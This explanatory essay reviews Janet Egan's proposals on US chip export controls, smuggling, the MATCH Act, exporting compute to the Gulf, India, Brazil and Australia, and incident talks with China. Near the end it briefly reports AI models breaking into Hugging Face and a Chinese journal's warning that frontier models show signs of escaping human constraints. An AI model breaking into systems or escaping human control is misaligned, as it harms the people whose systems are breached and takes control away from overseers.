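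Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Egan write in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that China has no commercial EUV machines but can buy most models of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water to focus it. In 2024, ASML sold 70% of its machines of this kind to Chinese buyers. Chinese factories have learned to expose the same layer of a chip several times, which draws finer lines than a single exposure can. This method is slow and ruins many chips, but a country with plenty of money and electricity can make up for poor chips by using more of them.

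Restricting maintenance may be a quicker way to limit China's chipmaking. Nie, Dorsey and Egan cite an expert who says that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months. They think the machines in China would deteriorate significantly within a year without this servicing. American companies already face restrictions on selling and servicing equipment for Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies often do not, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* points out.

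The MATCH Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced on 2 April 2026, would close this gap. It would ban the sale and servicing of critical tools to advanced chip factories in China, including those of Huawei and SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. Factories in China controlled by American or allied companies would be exempt. Allied governments would have 150 days to make enough progress on matching rules. If they did not, the United States would apply its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology, unless it issued a national security waiver. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that the act would also prevent future presidents from dropping the existing equipment controls without Congress.

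Egan and Nie support the MATCH Act in CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). They admit that Washington is asking allied firms to give up Chinese revenue while American firms sell chips there, and they want Washington to tighten its own chip controls too. Their response to concerns about diplomatic damage is weak. They say that allies have already absorbed major shocks from American trade policy and that one more is unlikely to be the breaking point. But in July 2025 Egan had warned that unilateral restrictions were pushing allies to look for alternatives to American technology. The act's threat might work because allies don't have those alternatives yet, but it gives them another reason to seek them.

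### Smuggling and weak enforcement

Poor enforcement has caused much of the damage to the controls. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. By comparison, the Trump administration put Huawei's own production at about 200,000 chips a year in 2025. Journalists found three shipments worth at least $103 million each, when BIS's annual enforcement budget was $57 million. Huawei also got more than 2.9 million chips from TSMC through a shell company. It used them in its Ascend processors, so some of China's apparent progress in making AI chips came from Taiwanese manufacturing.

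Egan wants more specialist staff at BIS, where the licensing workload has doubled in a decade and employees still use computer systems from the early 2000s. She also wants chips whose location can be verified. A trusted server would send a signal to the chip and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Egan says this needs no major new hardware. It would help investigators find chips that are moved from Malaysia to China, for example, but it would do nothing about chips that the United States has licensed for China, or about Chinese users who log in remotely to chips in other countries. She is much more cautious about switches for disabling chips remotely, because hackers might find them.

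Even location checks could reduce sales of American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that enforcement features in American chips give foreign competitors an opportunity.

Finally, she wants BIS to have staff who work with the governments of four other countries in the chip supply chain, because American controls on equipment achieve little if another supplier fills the order. The Netherlands and Japan make critical equipment, Germany's Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, and South Korea is a major producer of high-bandwidth memory.

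### The case against controls

The most serious objection is that controls strengthen the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia, which left Huawei with few demanding customers. Controls sent those customers to Huawei, bringing it revenue and engineers' feedback that no state subsidy can replace. Even if controls delay China for some years, it could end up with a complete supply chain that the United States cannot influence. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks back at CoCom, the body Western countries used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and questions whether controls on China will be as powerful as their advocates claim.

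Egan and her co-authors reply that China made self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015, years before the chip controls, and has put close to $100 billion into its main chip fund. They also argue that Chinese engineers learn chipmaking from the foreign machines and technicians that arrive when sales are unrestricted. These arguments answer the objection about Beijing's intentions better than the one about Huawei's customers. But in 2026 Beijing itself protected Huawei's market by keeping H200s out, so more American sales probably would not have taken those customers away.

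The history of EUV is the best evidence for both sides. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine that would not be commercially usable before 2030. If that is right, the 2019 ban will have kept China from using its own EUV machines commercially for at least eleven years, but China is also on the way to having one. Whether the ban counts as a success depends on how much those years matter.

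Critics also say that controls cost American firms a huge market and the research money it brings in. For chips, the cost has been small so far. When Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the question with Egan in 2025, Nvidia already had buyers for every advanced chip it could make. The $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in autumn 2026 was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua put at $115.8 billion in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). The loss would hurt more if demand elsewhere fell. Equipment makers are more exposed, and the MATCH Act would mostly hurt Dutch and Japanese companies.

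Winter-Levy, who favours controls, conceded that selling chips makes much more sense if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A few years' delay matters little if nothing decisive happens in that time. Egan's reasoning doesn't depend entirely on a breakthrough, since she also wants American companies to supply the AI that other countries use in medicine and science, and a China short of chips has few to export. But that benefit is mostly commercial and diplomatic, and it would be hard to justify coercing close allies for that alone.

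Bresnick (2026), another supporter of controls, argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's restrictions on rare earth exports frightened the US administration into giving up long-term advantage for short-term calm. Retaliation could also make Washington back down from Egan's proposals. Nie, Dorsey and Egan accept that tighter equipment controls would "inevitably invite Chinese retaliation", but they do not estimate the damage.

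### Has the gap widened?

In July 2025 Egan forecast that the US–China gap in AI capability should widen if technical trends held and chip controls increasingly hindered China. The baseline in her report is the little more than four months between OpenAI's release of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well.

By late 2026 the public gap was no wider. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The one-month difference from the four-month R1 figure means little, because that figure compares two models and Raschka used a broad set of benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group, put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are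 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That gap is longer, but there is no comparable figure from early 2025 to show whether it has grown.

Egan's growth rates suggest one reason. More compute and better algorithms together double the effective power of frontier training about every 3.3 months. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and the Foundation for American Innovation puts China's share at 15%. If Chinese developers had a fifth as much compute for their best models as American developers, and equally good algorithms, they would be about seven and a half months behind. They would stay that far behind as long as the ratio held, so the gap would widen only if America's relative lead in chips kept growing.

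Chinese developers have apparently done better than that rough calculation, and distillation may be part of the reason. Distilling a model means training a new one on its outputs, which takes a fraction of the compute. Many people believe that DeepSeek did this with o1, though Egan allows that it may have picked up OpenAI's methods through gossip at Silicon Valley parties. A short gap may therefore reflect how fast Chinese companies can copy American models more than whether they could lead. Chip controls do not prevent this copying, so American companies would have to detect and block it themselves.

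The controls also never had a proper test. Egan said in 2025 that DeepSeek had probably trained on Nvidia H100s that were smuggled into China or arrived before the controls took full effect. The licensed H200s are a less likely explanation for Kimi's performance, since very few had reached China by mid-July 2026. Part of Egan's forecast also depended on the controls hindering China more and more, but Washington spent much of the period relaxing them.

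The gap between American and Chinese models could be wider than public releases suggest. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. If American companies are withholding more capable models than they did in early 2025, the gap between public models will shrink even if Chinese developers aren't catching up. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't measure the unreleased models of either country.

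Rankings of the best models also don't measure how much AI a country can run, which is what a chip shortage should limit most. One successful training run can put a company near the top, but it needs more chips for every additional user and AI agent. Egan's forecast could be right about how much work China can get out of its best model even if it is wrong about that model's quality. Measuring how much AI each country actually runs would be a better test.

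## Sharing computing power with allies and partners

Chip controls limit what China can buy, but many other countries also want AI data centres. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan argues that the United States should supply these countries before China can. The largest clusters, which can train the most capable models, would stay in the United States and its closest allies. Under security conditions, American companies would provide other countries with subfrontier compute, which is enough computing power to run AI and train smaller models but not the most capable ones.

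### Why Egan wants to export compute

Egan's main precedent is 5G. Huawei equipment was already in networks around the world, including in the United States and Britain, before technical analysis showed that an operator cannot protect a 5G network from the company that supplies it. Removing the equipment has been slow and expensive. Congress added $3 billion in late 2024 to help rural American carriers finish removing it, and the British operator BT estimated its own costs at about $646 million over five years. Egan expects Chinese companies to try to supply AI data centres around the world in the same way. She thinks governments will accept inferior technology if the better kind costs too much or is too hard to get.

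She also describes how China has punished trading partners. In 2010, when Norway supplied about 90% of China's imported salmon, the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. China then restricted Norwegian salmon, citing contamination, and by 2013 Norway's share had fallen below 30%. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China banned Australian rock lobster. More than 90% of Australia's rock lobster exports had been going to China.

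Norway and Australia depended on China as a customer, whereas a country with Chinese data centres would depend on it as a supplier. Egan's time in government offers a closer parallel. In an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (2026), she recalled that China restricted exports of urea in 2021. Australian trucks needed it for their exhaust fluid, and the country had only a few weeks' supply. She saw no evidence that China meant to hurt Australia, but relying on one supplier was still dangerous.

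American suppliers can create the same danger. One of Egan's examples of the benefits of leadership is the 2012 American campaign to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. A government in Brazil or Europe could easily see that as a reason to avoid American data centres.

The difficulty of getting enough electricity at home gives the United States a reason to build even its frontier clusters abroad. Egan cites one estimate that training a leading model will take five gigawatts by 2030, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and another of eight gigawatts. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. She adds that recent American reactors took an average of ten years and five months to build, compared with six years and seven months in China. The American average covers only two reactors, both at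 one plant in Georgia, so the grid delays are better evidence of the difficulty.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration tried to manage the spread of compute with the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule it issued a week before leaving office in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and countries under embargo could buy none. Most of the world, including Poland, Israel and India, fell in between. Buyers there could get up to about 1,700 of the most advanced chips without a licence, and more if they met security standards and gave up their dependence on Chinese technology. American companies could build data centres abroad but had to keep most of their AI compute at home.

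Two days after the rule's release, Egan discussed it in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* by Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025), a Lawfare podcast. She liked the rule's openness, since governments usually make national security decisions in what she called a "black box". Heim stressed that few buyers in the middle tier had ever planned a cluster large enough to hit the limits. Egan agreed about the practical effect but replied that "the perception matters", because Washington was publicly telling other countries that it would decide the future of AI. She still did not expect the United States to lose much of the AI chip market because of distrust. She said the supply chain was too narrow for anyone to copy cheaply, and that countries had complained for years about relying on China for critical minerals but had not paid for an alternative.

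In April 2025, Egan and Spencer Michaels endorsed the rule's security goals in CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion*. They wanted to keep something like caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had the means to overtake the United States, and to make small exports easy for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect.

By July, Egan was more critical. She still called the goals "fundamentally sound" but thought imposing the rule without consulting allies had pushed them to look for other suppliers, a risk she had played down in January. Poland's deputy prime minister had called the rule "incomprehensible", and the Dutch parliament had voted for a national cloud under Dutch control. It's hard to know how much of this the rule caused, because the Trump administration was imposing record tariffs in the same months, and Egan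 says she did not assess their effect.

### The Gulf deals

Egan wants a different deal with each kind of partner. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and rulers who can override planning rules, so they could build computing clusters that rival American ones. She would keep them as customers and investors but set limits to stop them from taking the lead.

The UAE deal of May 2025 is the largest test of this idea. It includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where work on the first gigawatt had started by that summer. The deal reportedly allows the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would get 20% of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. For every facility G42 builds in the UAE, it must build an equivalent one in the United States.

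It is hard to call these quantities subfrontier. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the largest AI data centre in the world at the time reportedly had around 200,000 Nvidia H100s. One year of the UAE's quota would be two and a half times as many chips, and newer ones. Five gigawatts is also what Egan expects a frontier training run to need by 2030. The deal is still close to her strategy because American companies would control most of the chips. She asks that the Gulf states not overtake the United States in compute, but leaves it unclear whether an American company could train its best model in Abu Dhabi.

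Egan calls for strong physical and digital security at the sites, checks on who is renting the compute, and measures to prevent chips from being moved on to China. In a May 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, she said that inspections and location tracking could deal fairly well with smuggling. Remote access worried her more, because a Chinese company could rent chips through a shell company without owning any. Data centre operators would have to investigate large customers as banks do, which American law did not require even within the United States. She thought adequate safeguards would be "very difficult but not impossible".

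She also doubts that G42 has broken with China. The company agreed to give up its Chinese partnerships and technology to get American chips for a facility that Microsoft runs. But its Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that only operators approved by the US government could run the data centres, and The National (2025) lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among his examples. The chips came slowly. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 was still arguing in October 2025 that it could safely own advanced chips, after the administration reportedly left it out of the first export deal. That November, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Just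 Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes this as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Each would have a fiftieth of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. Even if G42 got all 35,000 processors, it would have about a third of its reported yearly share.

The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute wants the department to publish. In January 2025, Egan praised a rule that let buyers know the conditions in advance. The Gulf deals went back to private negotiation, so outsiders cannot check whether the terms include the safeguards she asked for.

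Saudi Arabia is a harder case in one way, because it has not claimed to be cutting its technology ties with China. Huawei is its main 5G supplier. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, aims to have a 6.6-gigawatt facility by 2034. Egan would negotiate limits on compute. She would also offer training and AI applications alongside the chips, because Saudi officials told her they cared just as much about skills and start-ups.

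### India and Brazil

Egan chose India and Brazil because they are large emerging economies that China could bring under its influence. India has already banned more than 200 Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. She proposes that the two governments design an AI agreement together, with projects in public services and drug development. India's ties with Russia are the main security problem, and Egan notes that AI chips have reached Russia through India.

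Brazil will be harder to win over. It has more than half of Latin America's data centre capacity and plans to design its own AI processors. It also let Huawei into its 5G networks despite American pressure, partly because Huawei was much cheaper. Egan would have the United States sell Brazil large numbers of chips only with controls that stop Chinese users from remotely accessing frontier levels of compute. In return, the United States would offer cooperation on uses such as agriculture. A government that wants independence from both the United States and China may not think this a good trade.

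Both offers depend on useful applications, which Egan thinks American companies neglect as they race to build more general AI. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), she welcomed the Trump administration's plan to export complete packages of chips, models and software. A country that gets a working medical or farming system has less reason to build everything itself.

### Australia, Britain and Pine Gap

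Egan would have only Australia and the United Kingdom host frontier clusters. A training run might produce unexpected and dangerous abilities, and she wants only the most trusted allies to handle them. She would arrange this through AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which began with nuclear submarines. Britain has expensive electricity but would contribute researchers and its AI Security Institute. Australia would contribute land, sunlight and political stability.

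Egan suggests that Australia could host a remote data centre, built to American security standards, that works in a similar way to Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the desert near Alice Springs. Australia and the United States established Pine Gap by treaty in 1966, and the US government operates it with American and Australian staff.

Pine Gap shows that Australia can protect American secrets for decades, but it is a weaker guide to how much influence hosting a data centre would bring. The base belongs to governments, and its location suits the satellites it serves, so the United States can't easily move it, while a private company could put its next training cluster in another country.

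By August 2026 Egan was making the case from Australia's side. She told Walker that Australia should host several gigawatts of training compute and ask in return for access to frontier models, a small share of the compute for public research, and information about the companies' models, including those they use only internally. She argued that training clusters would give Australia more influence than data centres that only run models, because companies want to train in one or two places and would find it expensive to leave. She sees copyright as the main obstacle because AI companies won't pay for licences in Australia, as doing so would weaken their claim in American courts that training is fair use.

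Walker questioned whether Australia could ever host enough compute. Egan had heard others suggest 20% to 30% of the world's total, which Walker calculated would be at least 20 gigawatts by 2030. Australia had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds. Egan replied that hosting half of one leading company's training compute would be very valuable. By the estimates they discussed, OpenAI would have about six gigawatts for training in 2027, so Australia would need about three, which is still twice its existing capacity.

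Hosting would not guarantee access either. Washington could order a company to cut off foreign users, and if Australia shut down the company's data centre in response, the United States could retaliate. Egan thinks the Netherlands would probably lose a trade war if it used ASML to put pressure on Washington. She therefore wants Australia to rely on "soft leverage", with the AI company lobbying Washington on its behalf. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes that Australia negotiate for "unconditional capability parity" with American users, a much stronger assurance than a company's lobbying could provide.

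A large cluster could also be a military target. Walker noted that data centres in the Gulf had become targets in that year's war between the United States and Iran. Egan answered that Pine Gap was already a target, so Australia would take on little new risk, and that builders could put ten kilometres of solar panels between clusters. Spacing would help, but Australia would still be worse off with several new targets than with Pine Gap alone. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats the choice of safe locations as unsettled.

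### Chips in autocracies

Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the case for caution in the same set of interviews by The Cipher Brief. She said that the Gulf monarchies have a record of surveillance and human rights abuses, that a current partner may later become a competitor, and that the United States will not get the chips back soon once they are there. Adamson had visited a data centre in the UAE and found many of its controls robust, but she stressed that the Commerce Department would need the capacity to keep checking them. Eight Democratic senators also asked for human rights safeguards.

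Egan argues that a democracy test would leave the United States without a deal, so Washington should look at where interests align. She also rejects the warning that strict conditions will send the Gulf states to China, because in 2025 China could not meet its own demand for AI chips. This second argument is persuasive, and it means Washington could have asked for more. But the safeguards she lists for the UAE address theft, smuggling and Chinese access. None of them would stop a Gulf government from using American chips to watch its own people, which is a problem for a strategy meant to spread democratic technology.

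### Partners who want independence

Some governments may want to rely less on the United States whatever it offers. Microsoft is developing a cloud service for the Abu Dhabi government that gives it more local control. Egan's main remedy is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so the cloud company cannot read it. Confidential computing would reassure a government that fears American spying, but not one that fears Washington might switch the service off.

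When European leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She estimated that technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026).

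The plans support Egan's warning that allies would look for alternatives, but also her earlier doubt that they would pay for a full break. The €30 billion is about a twentieth of what leading American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. European centres would still need advanced chips, and Nvidia dominates that market. Europe could become less dependent on American cloud companies but still rely on American chip designers, which would leave Washington's export controls as powerful as before.

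### What is easy to replace

Egan puts infrastructure ahead of models because she thinks customers can swap models "with relative ease", while data centres are so expensive to replace that customers will keep the same supplier for decades. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees challenges the idea that models are easy to swap. They found American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They warned that removing the models would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

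Both claims can be true, because they describe different customers. A company that sends questions to a standard model over the internet can often change suppliers quickly. One that has retrained a model on its own data and built products around it would have to repeat much of that work to switch, then test the results. Finding every copy across the economy would take longer. The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so their estimate may be too high, but Egan's claim is too broad for open-weight models.

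Her claim about infrastructure is also too broad. Her own examples of Google and Anthropic show that a large customer can change chip suppliers. The buildings and power lines last for decades, but the host country can use them to run another supplier's chips. American influence is therefore likely to last longer where an American company runs the data centre than where a firm like G42 owns the chips. But even a data centre under American control can run a Chinese model, as companies in the United States already do.

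### Standards and incidents with China

Egan wants the United States to shape AI standards with its allies, but she thinks those standards should eventually include China, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory or data centre could hurt Americans too. She cites intelligence assessments that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory. The origin remains disputed, but her argument depends only on the disease having spread from China and killed more than a million Americans.

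She also thinks Washington should discuss incident response with adversaries. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could have broken into a Chinese company instead. Chinese officials would then have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack.

Egan, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese AI companies, told Walker that the companies seem to expect their government to decide which risks are acceptable. Contacts between companies are therefore unlikely to be enough, though she and Scanlon had not expected much from the Trump–Xi summit either.

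Beijing showed signs of shared concern that autumn. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Neither step commits China to telling Washington about an accident. But an agreement on whom to call after an accident, and how soon, would require much less of both governments than a slowdown, because neither would have to inspect the other's data centres.
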